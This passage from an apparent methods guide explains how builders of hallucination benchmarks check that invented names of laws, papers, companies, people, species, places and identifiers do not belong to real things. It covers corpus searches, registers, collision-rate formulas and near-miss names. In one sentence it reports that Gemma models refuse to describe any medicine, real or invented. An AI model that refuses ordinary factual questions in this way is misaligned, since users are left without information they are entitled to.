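The filter relies on infini-gram, a tool for counting phrases in very large corpora, and on version 1.7 of Dolma, which holds more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Dolma's 15 sources include web pages, academic publications, computer code, books and encyclopedias. Infini-gram lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are adjacent. To count them, the tool finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 41 halvings for 2.3 trillion positions. Counting is fast, but the list needs an enormous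 amount of storage, which Jung and Gonen warn may make the method impractical for teams with few resources. For small sets they suggest a web search API instead.

Infini-gram is case-sensitive, so Jung and Gonen searched for each item in four forms: as generated, in uppercase, with each word capitalized, and in lowercase. They discarded any item that had a match in any form. The surviving items alone account for about 250,000 searches. They don't report in the main text how many candidates the filter discarded.

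This rule probably discards many names that refer to nothing, because a match means only that the words occur in that order somewhere in Dolma, perhaps by chance or in another invented name. The method can always generate more candidates, so losing these matters little.

The rule is much looser in the other direction. Zero matches show that none of the four forms occurs in Dolma, according to the index, but something in the world could still fit the name, as some of the published examples show.

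- One of the generated entities is "Battle for Wagner". In July 1863, during the American Civil War, Union troops twice attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina. The exact phrase may well have no match in Dolma, while "Battle of Fort Wagner" must have many. A model that is asked what the event was about and describes the 1863 assault has made a sensible reading of the question, but the judge could easily mark it as a fabrication.
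- "Levamisole dermatitis" is one of the terms. Levamisole is a real drug against parasitic worms, and skin reactions are among its known side effects. Anyone who knows this will take the phrase to mean a skin inflammation that the drug causes. Zero matches mean that nobody in Dolma used these two words together, which is different from the condition not existing.
- "Dock Hill miners' strike" contains an apostrophe. Many websites print a curly one, and a search for the straight one would not match it. The four forms also leave out mixed capitals, such as "Dock Hill Miners' strike".

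Infini-gram may also miss some exact occurrences, because it compares tokens instead of letters. The tokenizer can split a name differently when it directly follows an opening bracket or quotation mark than when it follows a space.

Jung and Gonen concede that real concepts may have slipped through, and write that it is inherently hard to define whether a concept exists because speakers can always combine words in new ways. Their corpus also lacks concepts coined after its 2023 cutoff. A tester could reduce the problem by asking a specialist to read a sample of the surviving terms, since a doctor would recognize "levamisole dermatitis".

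### When the corpus is the model's own training data

Searching the tested model's training text removes some of the doubts. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) studied whether models become vaguer when they know nothing about the subject of a question, so it needed names that did not appear in the models' training text. The researchers took real people, companies, products and television programmes from a dataset based on Wikipedia and asked Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, to replace each name with an invented one of a similar background, such as an Australian-sounding name for the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper.

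The researchers tested only the Pythia models, which were trained entirely on The Pile, a public text collection, so searching The Pile with infini-gram shows directly what text was in their training data. The researchers sampled 1,000 names for each of eight kinds of fact (such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters), half of them real and half invented, and counted the matches for each name. In the training part of The Pile, the median number of matches was between 112 and 1,989 for the real names, depending on the kind of fact, and between 0 and 2 for the invented ones.

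Srinivas and colleagues take this as support for their method, and it probably is for comparing large groups of names. But a median of 2 means at least half of the invented names in that group occur two or more times in the training data. Jung and Gonen's rule would have excluded all of these. Srinivas and colleagues didn't filter name by name because they had several invented names for each real one and considered the full check impractical.

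Matches were most common among invented people whose place of birth or death the models had to complete. Srinivas and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a name was real or invented, and it did worst on this group. They suggest this may be because some of the invented names occur in the training data. A match shows only that someone or something in The Pile has the name, not that a person with the right nationality and profession exists. Still, the matches confirm that a model asked for a plausible personal name will often produce one already in use.

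The same study includes an unintended test of coverage. The researchers also searched the validation part of The Pile, a much smaller sample that the developers had set aside. There the median number of matches for real names was between 0 and 2. So for at least one kind of fact, half or more of the real names had no match, even though every one of them came from Wikipedia. An empty result from a small corpus is therefore almost no evidence that a name is invented.

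The training part did far better, but its high counts for real names overstate its coverage. The Pile includes Wikipedia, so names from Wikipedia were certain to do well, whereas a check tends to miss real things that have no encyclopedia article. The share of Jung and Gonen's real concepts with zero matches in Dolma would directly estimate how much their filter misses, but this estimate would also be too low, because Dolma includes encyclopedias and many of the concepts came from Wikipedia or Wikidata.

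### What "nothing found" is worth

Suppose testers generate 1,000 candidate names, 100 of which happen to refer to real things. Their search catches 80% of the real names and never rejects an invented one. It removes 80 names and leaves 920, of which 20, or about 2.2%, are real.

In general, let $p$ be the share of candidates that are real before any check and $s$ the search's coverage. The collision share among the survivors follows from Bayes' rule:

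$$c = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)} = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

The table shows what this gives for other values.

| Real before the search | Search finds 50% of real things | Search finds 80% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 4.8% |

How testers make up names matters as much as the search. Coined words such as Brindlemoor probably belong near the top of the table, and a mediocre search is enough for them. Plausible personal names probably belong at the bottom, or even below it. For those names, even a search that found 95% of real people would leave a collision rate of nearly 5%, which is more than the best model's whole fabrication rate on Bang and colleagues' generated names. Changing how the names are made may therefore help more than another round of searching.

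A second search could catch most of the real names that the first one missed. If it also finds 80% of real things, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, it catches 16 of the remaining 20. That leaves 4 real names among 904, or about 0.4%.

Real searches aren't independent in this way. Google, Bing and Brave index much of the same web, and all of them have trouble finding the same things, such as a shop that never had a website, a local festival that only a printed newspaper covered, or a person whose name appears in a scanned document that no one has converted to text. If the first engine missed a name for one of these reasons, the second probably will too.

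Suppose that no engine can find 15 of the 100 real names, and that each engine independently finds about 94% of the other 85, so that its overall coverage is still 80%. The first engine again misses 20 real names. The second finds nearly all of the five that can be found, but none of the other 15. About 15 real names remain among 915 items, or 1.7%. The second search has cut the collision share by about a quarter, rather than the four fifths calculated by assuming that the engines' misses are independent.

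It helps to choose searches that fail for different reasons. After an English-language query in Google, the same query in Bing will add less than a query in the local language, a map, a newspaper archive or an email to a local resident. How useful a second search is depends on the share it finds of the real things the first one missed, which testers can estimate from their controls. If they run both searches on 200 obscure real items and the first misses 40, they can count how many of those 40 the second finds.

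The number of rejected candidates is useful for the same reason. If a search rejects a share $r$ of the candidates because they are real, then $r = ps$, and the formula becomes

$$c = \frac{r(1-s)}{s(1-r)}$$

Testers can calculate the collision share from the share of names the search rejected, without guessing how many candidates were real. In the example, the search rejected 8% of the names, which at 80% coverage again gives a collision share of 2.2%. If Bang and colleagues had published the number of names that the Brave search rejected, readers could work out the collision share for any coverage they considered realistic. The formula assumes that every rejected name belongs to a real thing that fits the item. If testers also reject namesakes and chance matches, $r$ is too high and the formula overstates the collision share.

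*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports no matches for 47 names. If the search had at least a 6% chance of rejecting each name, all 47 would pass at most about one time in twenty. If 6% is taken as the upper limit for $r$, a search that finds 80% of real things leaves a collision share of at most about 1.6%, or less than one of the 47 names. If the search finds only 30%, the limit is about 15%, or seven names. The names are coined words, so 80% seems closer to the truth, but readers can't check the coverage without the search engine and the queries.

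### Asking a model with search to decide

Opening every page for thousands of names takes a long time, but language models with web search can now do much of the reading. Testers give the model the name and the description, and it runs queries, reads the pages and reports whether the thing exists. It can handle searches that don't require an exact match better than a script, because it can recognize when a result is about something else. It can also search in several languages without a translator.

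*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available measurement of such labels. The study aimed to train a detector that flags invented details while a model is still writing. To get the large number of labelled examples this required, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, pick out each name, date, place and citation in long answers from other models. Claude then searched for evidence and labelled each item as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information.

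The researchers checked the labels in two ways. First, a person who also used web search independently labelled 50 items and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%, and the figure doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. Second, the researchers paraphrased Wikipedia passages and inserted known errors. Over 100 such samples, Claude caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

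These two error rates have different consequences when checking invented names. Flagging a correct detail is like deciding that a real thing doesn't exist, which leaves the name of something real in the test. Missing an inserted error is like deciding that an invented thing is real, in which case the testers only lose a good item.

At these rates, the model labels about 16 of the 100 real names among the earlier 1,000 candidates as nonexistent, so they stay in. It correctly keeps about 725 of the 900 invented names and throws out 175. The collision share is therefore 16 out of 741, or about 2.1%, almost the same as for an ordinary search that finds 80% of real things. But the model discards about a fifth of the invented names, and these make up two thirds of everything it rejects.

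The true collision share would probably be higher than calculated. The unchanged details came from Wikipedia, which search engines cover well. A model with search may miss far more than 16% of the shops, minor conferences and local events whose names testers tend to reuse by accident. If it missed half, the collision share would be about 6.5%. The model might also wrongly reject fewer good names than the 19.4% figure implies. Many of the inserted errors were presumably wrong details about real subjects, and it may be easier to confirm that a company doesn't exist than to notice that its founding date is off by a year.

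A model that uses the same search engine as the testers is not an independent second search. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat assistants with web search often decline to answer questions about the concepts the two had invented, and they think this is probably because the search returns nothing. They add that in languages other than English, a search may find too little about concepts that do exist, and the model may then decline to answer about those too. A model that checks names would make the same mistake and declare a real festival in a small town nonexistent because its search engine had no page about it. Its explanation of why the festival can't be real, however fluent, would not be further evidence.

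It therefore makes sense to let the model sort the candidates but not approve them. When it labels an item as real, it should give the address of a page that a person can check in a minute or so. This would recover most of the 175 good items in the example. Obeso and colleagues grouped the verdict "insufficient information" with "not supported" and counted both as hallucinated, which suits a detector of unsupported details. In a check for existence, however, "insufficient information" marks the names for which the search was weakest, and a person should repeat the search for those names by hand, starting with the local language.

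## Checking registers for each kind of entity

A register can settle some of the names that a web search leaves in doubt, but how much a failed lookup proves depends on the register. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has 99 articles, so Article 120 doesn't exist. OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly works, has hundreds of millions of entries but doesn't include every paper, so failing to find a title there only makes it less likely that the paper exists.

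### Complete and partial registers

The text of the GDPR is a complete register of its own articles, while OpenAlex is a partial register of papers. The collision share after a search is $c = p(1-s)/(1-ps)$, where $s$ is the register's coverage. A complete register has $s = 1$, so $c$ is zero however many of the candidate names were real at the start. With a partial register, testers have to estimate $s$. They can't calculate it from the number of entries alone, because they would also need to know how many real things of that kind there are.

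Registers tend to be complete when registration brings the thing into existence. A British limited company exists from the day the registrar incorporates it, and a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code for a paper or dataset) exists once a registration agency records it. Cafés, villages and beetles exist before anyone lists them, so some may be missing from registers.

Even a complete register covers only one kind of entity in one place. If "Brindlemoor Books Ltd" isn't on the British company register, no such company exists there. A bookshop called Brindlemoor Books could still exist, because sole traders don't have to register with Companies House. The lookup therefore proves that the entity doesn't exist only if the test question asks about the company, not the shop.

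Search boxes fail too, so testers need controls for registers as well as for web searches.

### Laws, bills and court cases

Statutes are the easiest to check, because any article number beyond the last one does not exist. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, used this to mark replies automatically when testing three free models on the GDPR and on Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The Saudi law has 43 articles, so a model that cited Article 57 had invented it.

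Testers can use the same rule to write questions, with some care. Legislators often insert new articles between old ones and add letters to their numbers, so testers have to look up whether an "Article 17a" exists. Legislators can also add articles at the end, which would make an invented number real later. Other numbered parts of a law can have higher numbers than its articles. The GDPR opens with 173 recitals, paragraphs that explain its purpose, and recital 150 is about fines. A model that describes "Article 150" as a provision on fines may have confused it with the recital.

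A bigger drawback is that a model may know that the GDPR has 99 articles and reject Article 120 for that reason alone.

Alrajeh avoided this by inventing the rule instead of the number. Of the 60 questions on each law, 18 were traps, such as asking which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. No article does, because the deadline is in the implementing regulations, a separate document. A tester has to know what every article says to write such a question, and a person can read all 43. Alrajeh had a researcher who knows Gulf data protection law check the answers against the official texts, and confirmed that no article, including any added by amendment, answered a trap. Alrajeh lists as a limitation that a single annotator can make mistakes.

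The models correctly declined to name an article on 89.3% of the GDPR traps but on only 50.0% of the Saudi ones. They did worst when a deadline existed only in the regulations, where 6 of 9 replies attached it to an article of the law. These traps are also the easiest for a tester to get wrong. If the question had asked about "Saudi data protection rules" instead of the law, the 72-hour deadline would have been real and the item would have been a collision.

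Another trap used Article 32 of the Saudi law, which an amendment repealed. Alrajeh argues that any subject a model attributes to the article is a fabrication "with zero ambiguity", and two of four replies described a subject for it. But Article 32 had content before the repeal, and some of the models' training text may describe it. A model that repeats the old content is out of date, like the one that names Tokyo as the latest Olympics, and isn't hallucinating by Bang and colleagues' definition. Testers who use repealed provisions should therefore ask about the current law and compare each wrong answer with the old text before calling it invented.

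Bills are harder to check because their numbers repeat. The US House of Representatives restarts its numbering at H.R. 1 with each new Congress, every two years, so an invented bill needs both a number and a Congress. Recent Congresses have each had about ten thousand House bills. Once a Congress has ended, its list of bills is final, so a number above its last one is as safe to use as Article 120 of the GDPR, which doesn't exist. Invented titles are much less safe, because members reintroduce failed bills, often under the same name.

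The United States has about 90,000 local governments and no common list of their ordinances. A tester who needs an invented ordinance should choose a town that publishes its whole code and read the relevant chapter, instead of searching for the ordinance's name.

Court cases also lack a complete register. Many trial court decisions never appear in any published collection, and many cases share names such as "Smith v. Jones". But a full citation gives a volume and page in a series of law reports, which anyone can look up. In 2023 lawyers in a New York case, *Mata v. Avianca*, filed a brief with decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had a citation to a page in the *Federal Reporter* that belongs to a different case. Checking the citation makes an invented case easy to rule out, but this isn't possible when a question gives only the parties'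 names.

### Papers

As with law reports, if an invented paper comes with a journal, volume and page range, testers can check that volume's table of contents to see whether the paper exists. Most tests give only a title and perhaps an author, so testers have to rely on databases.

Crossref, which registers DOIs for most journal articles, holds records of over 150 million works, according to İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*. Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, covers more than 200 million papers. The overview *OpenAlex* (2025) counted 271.3 million works in that database in November 2025. An optional expansion adds 192 million records with poorer metadata from university repositories and from DataCite, which registers DOIs mainly for datasets and other research outputs. A search without the expansion misses about 40% of OpenAlex's records, including many theses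 and reports that a plausible invented title might match.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of coverage in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a study of fabricated citations. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1%. Most of the failures they read were not academic works or had titles that their software had extracted badly. Using a language model to remove the non-academic references cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and using it to extract the remaining titles again cut the share to 1.54%. Some of the references still unmatched are fabricated, so the two databases together probably contain more than 98% of the academic works that these papers cite.

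That figure is too high for the papers a check is likely to miss. The sample includes only works cited at least once, and the citing papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, which are mostly in English. An uncited conference paper from a small university is much less likely to be in either database. The 98% figure also doesn't cover reports, blog posts and white papers, because Zhao and colleagues removed such references before calculating it. Testers who invent "a 2019 report by the Nordic Transport Council" can't rely on a paper database to confirm that it doesn't exist.

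OpenAlex is the best single choice for less well-known journals. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) reviews studies that found OpenAlex broader than Scopus, a commercial index, and the most extensive of three databases for African publications. They also found that many OpenAlex records lack a country or source type. A tester who limits a search to Kenyan journals may therefore miss a matching paper, so it's safer to search for the title alone.

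#### When software reports a real paper as missing

Several free tools now check reference lists for papers that don't exist, just as a tester looks up invented titles. When a tool flags a real paper, it makes the same mistake as a tester who leaves a real paper's title in the test set. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of these tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Of the references, 71 were correct, and 33 had a problem such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a DOI that led nowhere.

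| Tool | Databases it searches | Correct references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Problem references missed (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | ACL Anthology, arXiv, DBLP | 20 (28%) | 15 |
| Hallucinator | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed and others | 28 (39%) | 4 |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 34 (48%) | 2 |
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP, ACL Anthology | 36 (51%) | 1 |
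| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 53 (75%) | 9 |

These error rates are far higher than the 2% or so that Zhao and colleagues' figures imply, even though most of the tools search the same databases. This is partly because a tool can find the paper and still flag the reference if the year or an author seems not to match. Badalova and Mayr also blame errors in extracting references from PDF files, incomplete metadata and gaps in the databases. Searching more databases doesn't seem to help, since the tool that searches only three specialised ones wrongly flagged the fewest references. But that tool flagged fewer references of every kind, and so missed almost half of the bad ones. The sample comes from only three documents, so the ranking of the tools is uncertain.

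İlter's larger audit also found that extraction causes many of the failures. It covered 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI, and a version from January 2026 reports that 17.0% led to no record. İlter attributes 78.5% of those to garbled text from real papers. Only 48 citations resembled nothing in the databases. The split is rough, because İlter counted a citation as garbled when its best match was between 25% and 50% similar, letter by letter, and an invented title could easily be that similar to a real one in the same field. Another 32.3% of all the citations were inconclusive, and İlter concedes that the method can't distinguish a paper that nobody has indexed from one that doesn't exist. He later retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

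Testers type the titles themselves, so they avoid the extraction problem. If they search by title and read the closest matches, their coverage should be closer to Zhao and colleagues' figure than to the tools' results.

When a title has no match, some researchers look for positive evidence that it was fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education research, searched Semantic Scholar for 904 titles that it could not automatically link to a major publisher's records. The search returned nothing for 239 of them (26%). The researchers treated these only as candidates, because an indexing gap or an oddly formatted title would give the same result. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and it contained verifiably false details. A tester inventing a paper can include such a detail on purpose, for instance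 by naming a real journal and a year for which the journal's full contents are easy to read.

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built a reference checker with a third verdict, between real and fabricated, for cases that include blog posts and forum threads, whose existence a bibliographic database can't confirm. The program first checks a store of references it has already verified, which takes the fewest resources. It then follows any links in the reference, queries eight scholarly databases and finally searches the web, stopping as soon as it finds a real match. It never finds one for an invented item, so every item that stays in the test has gone through all four stages. The program classified 97.1% of the references in their synthetic benchmark correctly. This is weak evidence of how well it handles obscure papers, because they built the benchmark from well-documented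 entries in repositories such as DBLP and arXiv.

Finding a record isn't always proof either, because some databases now contain entries for papers that language models made up.

### Companies

National company registers are complete for incorporated companies, but most invented businesses in published tests are shops, restaurants and cafés, which may not be incorporated. The British register, Companies House, lists more than five million companies, but Britain also has about three million sole traders, who don't have to register with it. The United States has no national register, and each state keeps its own. OpenCorporates, a private database, combines records of over 200 million companies from more than 140 jurisdictions, but its coverage varies with what each register publishes.

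A shop's name is often different from the name on the company register. A company called K. L. Wong Trading might run a bookshop called Storyhouse, and a search of the register for "Storyhouse" would find nothing. Some US states and counties keep separate lists of trade names, under headings such as "doing business as" or "fictitious business name". For shops, testers should also search those lists, then an online map, which lists shops by the name customers see.

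Testers should also search for dissolved companies, because a model may have read about the bankruptcy of a firm that closed in 2009, for example. Registers often show only active companies unless the user changes a setting. Alternatively, testers can write the question so that it clearly concerns a business operating today, but a model might still reasonably describe the old firm and say that it closed, and a judge might count that as fabrication.

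WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, offers a free search of tens of millions of trademark records. It's a good place to look up an invented product brand, such as the printer brand JetPrintIMIO in HalluLens. But sellers can use a brand without registering it, so these records are incomplete too. Software package registries have a different problem, because anyone can register an unused name there after the test is published.

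### People

No register lists everyone alive, so testers have to estimate how many people share an invented name. Suppose that 0.1% of Americans have the chosen first name and 0.01% have the chosen surname. If the two were independent, the expected number of people with the full name in a population of 340 million would be

$$340{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.0001 = 34$$

With 34 expected namesakes, the chance that there are none is effectively zero. When the expected number $E$ is small, the chance of none is about $e^{-E}$. The table shows how rare both names need to be.

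| Share with the first name | Share with the surname | Expected namesakes in the US | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 34 | practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 3.4 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.34 | 71% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.034 | 97% |

Only about 3,400 Americans have each name in the last row. A name that rare may be unusual enough to make the item easier for a model to reject. The table covers only living people in one country.

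First names and surnames also aren't independent. Families choose first names that are common in their own community, so there are probably many more people called Elena Vasquez than the formula predicts, and fewer called Elena Nguyen. Testers who want plausible names will tend to pick combinations like Elena Vasquez, for which the formula gives too low a number.

Adding a description greatly reduces the expected number of real people who match an invented person. About 0.3% of Americans are doctors, so the expected number of doctors among the 34 namesakes is about 0.1. If the question also places the doctor in a city with 1% of the country's doctors, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

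Some professions have a complete register. Doctors in Britain must by law be on the General Medical Council's register to practise, and anyone can search it. Parliaments publish full lists of their past and present members. A tester who invents a British surgeon or a Canadian MP can therefore prove that no such person holds the post, which isn't possible for an invented novelist or consultant. As with the articles of a law, a model may have memorised the shorter lists, but it's unlikely to have memorised the name of every surgeon in Britain.

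### Species and medicines

Bang and colleagues used only registers to check their mixed names, which they made by swapping words between real ones. They produced 2,000 names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and dropped any already on their lists. For species they used ITIS, the Integrated Taxonomic Information System, which they describe as having over 145,000 records. For medicines they used a list of 250,000 products. They write that this "eliminates the need for further internet searches".

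The species list is too small to support that claim. The Catalogue of Life, an international project to list every described species, has more than two million. Bang and colleagues' list has 145,000 records, which would cover about 7% of those species even if every record were a species. ITIS has had over 800,000 names for years, so they may have used a partial copy or an old count, but even the full database would miss more than half. If 1% of the mixed names were real, a check with 7% coverage would only reduce that to about 0.93%.

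Few mixed names are real, which protects the test. A species name consists of a genus and a second word, the epithet. If a genus had 10 species and epithets came evenly from a pool of 100,000, a random epithet would produce a real species about once in 10,000 tries, or less than once in the 6,000 names of animals, plants and bacteria. Real names aren't so evenly spread. For example, the plant genus *Astragalus* has about 3,000 species, botanists have used the epithet *chinensis* ("from China") in many genera, and *Astragalus chinensis* is a real plant.

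A register check can also miss old species names. When biologists move a species to another genus, the old name stays in the literature. Linnaeus called the lion *Felis leo*, and biologists now call it *Panthera leo*. A program that swaps words between the names of a cat and a lion could produce *Felis leo*, and a register of only current names would not list it. Swapping tends to produce such names because it moves an epithet from one genus to another.

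Probably fewer than 1% of the mixed species names belong to real species. The lowest rate on the mixed set was 11.48%, so that many collisions would change the results very little. Bang and colleagues' conclusion may be right for species, but mainly because swapping rarely produces a real name. The register check adds very little. An extra check would have taken little effort. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) has a free service that looks up lists of species names, including many old ones, and a web search for a two-word Latin name would return few accidental matches.

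Testers can come close to proving that no bacterium has an invented name. Under the main naming code, a new bacterium's name becomes valid only after it appears in one particular journal, either in a paper or in the journal's lists of names first published elsewhere. The List of Prokaryotic Names with Standing in Nomenclature collects these names. A web search is still useful because some bacteria that nobody can grow in a laboratory have names outside this system. New fungus names have had to be registered since 2013, but a new animal or plant can still be named in an obscure printed journal without an entry in any central register.

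Medicines are the weak part of the mixed set, because swapping parts of their names is far more likely to produce a real product name than a swap between two genera is to produce a real species. A product's name often combines a brand with a form, and manufacturers sell the same brand as tablets, creams and injections. If a program replaces the last word of "Acivir Tablets" with the last word of another company's cream, it produces "Acivir Cream", a real product that HalluLens gives as an example of a nonexistent medicine. It is unknown whether the example came about this way.

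Bang and colleagues describe the list of medicines as covering manufacturers worldwide and credit it to one person, Shudhanshu Singh. No regulator keeps a worldwide register; each lists the products authorised in its own country, under names that may differ elsewhere. An invented medicine is therefore safest when the question names a country with a searchable official list, such as the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods. Testers should search for the brand alone as well as the full name, because a real Acivir tablet would be reason enough to drop an invented Acivir cream.

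Bang and colleagues noticed that the Gemma models refuse to describe any medicine, real or not, so invented medicine names that matched real ones did not affect these models' results.

### Places and businesses on maps

Countries are easy to check because the United Nations lists its 193 members, and only a handful of disputed or partly recognised states fall outside that list. Smaller places are harder because GeoNames, a free gazetteer of about 12 million places, covers towns and large rivers well but leaves out many hamlets, streams and local names for hills. For "Dornwick Plateau", a made-up name in an earlier study, a national mapping agency's list would be better than GeoNames if the question named a country. Otherwise, a tester would have to search every country's gazetteer.

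Businesses on a map change much faster. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of what models know about cities such as Beijing, London and New York. One question is which of three options is a point of interest in Beijing: Silver Spoon Cafe, Haidian Library or neither. Choosing the café counts as fabricating an entity. A language model, Llama-3.1-405B, invented plausible places like the café, and the researchers removed any that appeared in their own database. They had built it from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and a free list of places from the company Foursquare.

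Both sources are incomplete, and the researchers reduced the coverage further by filtering out records of doubtful quality to make sure that their correct answers were true. That is sensible for Haidian Library, which has to be real. But even a doubtful record of a Silver Spoon Cafe is a reason to drop that invented name, and the filter would delete the record. Testers should therefore keep the unfiltered data and check invented names against it.

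Most cafés in Beijing have Chinese names, and a database may list a café only under its Chinese name. If that name means "silver spoon", a comparison of English names will miss it, but a model that translates the name could reasonably pick it. China also restricts private mapping, which limits what volunteers can add to OpenStreetMap there.

Wang and colleagues also tested less well-known regions, where the models did worse. They attributed this to the models' more limited knowledge of these places. Volunteers and companies have probably mapped these regions less thoroughly too, so more of the invented names there may belong to real places missing from the maps. Both may have lowered the scores, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

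Testers sometimes use Wikipedia as a general register for all kinds of entities. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) measured how much it leaves out in *WildHallucinations*. They collected names from a million real conversations between people and a chatbot, used GPT-4o to remove ambiguous names, and searched Google for the rest. Of the 7,917 entities that remained, 52% had no Wikipedia page among the sources the researchers gathered. Coverage was best for science and history and worst for new or niche things.

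The true share could be higher, because the researchers kept only the top ten search results for each name and so counted an entity as missing if its Wikipedia page ranked eleventh. It could also be lower, because they dropped every entity left without a usable web page, and few of those are likely to be on Wikipedia. If a check against Wikipedia alone finds 48% of real things, and 10% of the candidate names are real, about 5.5% of the names that pass will still belong to real things. A recombined name that happens to be real may well be missing from Wikipedia, even if its parts come from there.

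### Identifiers that cannot belong to anyone

Some test items need a number or an address, such as an invented patient's insurance number, and testers can choose values that the issuing system will never assign. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) used records for 60 invented Swiss residents to test whether models reveal confidential data. Each record included a social security (AHV) number, a bank account number and an email address.

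An AHV number has 13 digits. The first three are always 756, and the last is a check digit that lets computers spot typing errors. The first twelve digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3 and the results added up. The check digit is the amount needed to reach the next multiple of ten. The invented number 756.4163.0888.49 gives a sum of 114, so its check digit would have to be 6. It is 9, so no authority can have issued the number.

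Random numbers with correct check digits could have belonged to real people. The nine free digits after the fixed 756 allow a billion numbers, and each of Switzerland's roughly nine million residents has one. A random valid number would therefore belong to somebody about 1% of the time, and a set of 60 would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one match.

Bank account numbers in the international IBAN format have two check digits after the country code. These digits equal 98 minus a remainder between 0 and 96, so they are always between 02 and 98. The invented accounts begin with CH00, which no bank can issue. The email addresses use example.org, one of a few domains that internet standards set aside for documentation. Nobody can register it, but it shows a real page explaining its purpose. For an invented website, an address ending in .invalid or .example is better because it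 never leads to a page.

Otroshi Shahreza left out phone numbers because a random Swiss one could belong to a real subscriber. In North America, numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199 are available for fiction, and Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, has set aside similar ranges for television drama. Otroshi Shahreza combined names, birth dates and street addresses at random and didn't check them against real people. A real namesake does little harm in that study, because the models were repeating records from their instructions, but it would matter if a test asked a model what it knew about one of the 60 people.

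Safe identifiers can also reveal that an entity is invented. A model that has seen example.org in thousands of programming tutorials may recognise it as a placeholder and decline to answer for that reason, which would make its fabrication rate look too low. A wrong check digit is harder to notice because the model would have to do the arithmetic.

An invented paper's identifier can match a real paper's even if it looks reserved for testing. Crossref uses DOIs beginning with 10.5555 for testing and examples, but the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, uses codes with the same beginning for real papers that have no registered DOI. One of them is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models.

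## Names close to something real

An invented name can be absent from every search result and register and still differ from a real name by only a letter, a word or a translation. This is a problem when someone who meant the real thing could have typed the test question. That person needs an informative answer, but the judge will count such an answer as a fabrication.

### Eight kinds of closeness

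The table gives an example of each kind. The village of Chumley and the American drug Losec are illustrations, and the other names come from published tests and surveys.

| Kind of closeness | Invented name | Real thing nearby |
|---|---|---|
| One letter away | Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong | Storehouse, a former British retail group |
| Sounds the same | Chumley, an English village | Cholmondeley in Cheshire, which people pronounce "Chumley" |
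| Words in another order | Ava Tropical depression | Cyclone Ava, which struck Madagascar in January 2018 |
| Namesake elsewhere | Cashmere, Oregon | Cashmere, Washington |
| Fictional character | Professor Eleanor Vance | The main character of *The Haunting of Hill House* |
| Translation | "Proper number", a mathematical term | 真数, a possible Chinese translation, which means the number whose logarithm one takes |
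| Old or alternative name | Losec, an American medicine | Prilosec, a stomach medicine that was called Losec in the US until 1990 |
| Phrase that describes something | Levamisole dermatitis | Skin damage from the drug levamisole |

The real name spelled most like the invented one isn't always the most harmful to the test. Storehouse differs from Storyhouse by one letter, but nobody who asks about a bookstore in Hong Kong means a British retail group. Ztoryhome, a Hong Kong café that the South China Morning Post profiled, differs by three letters, but it is the reason to drop the item because somebody who had only heard its name could easily type "Storyhouse".

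Fictional names need a separate check because models have read about them. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares statements about familiar fiction, such as SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom, with statements about names that a program assembled from common letter pairs. The researchers gave 21 models 100 statements of one kind as context, then asked whether an unrelated true statement was correct. The program's names generally made models withdraw more of their earlier correct judgments than the fictional names did, often more than half of them. The researchers also tested names with the same letter pairs as the fictional ones, and concluded that spelling alone doesn't explain the difference. A test set that mixes known fiction with new inventions is therefore likely to measure two different behaviours.

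They also left out any invented word that is a real word in some natural language, because a multilingual model might interpret it as the real word. Testers who invent names in English rarely check for this.

### Published items, checked again

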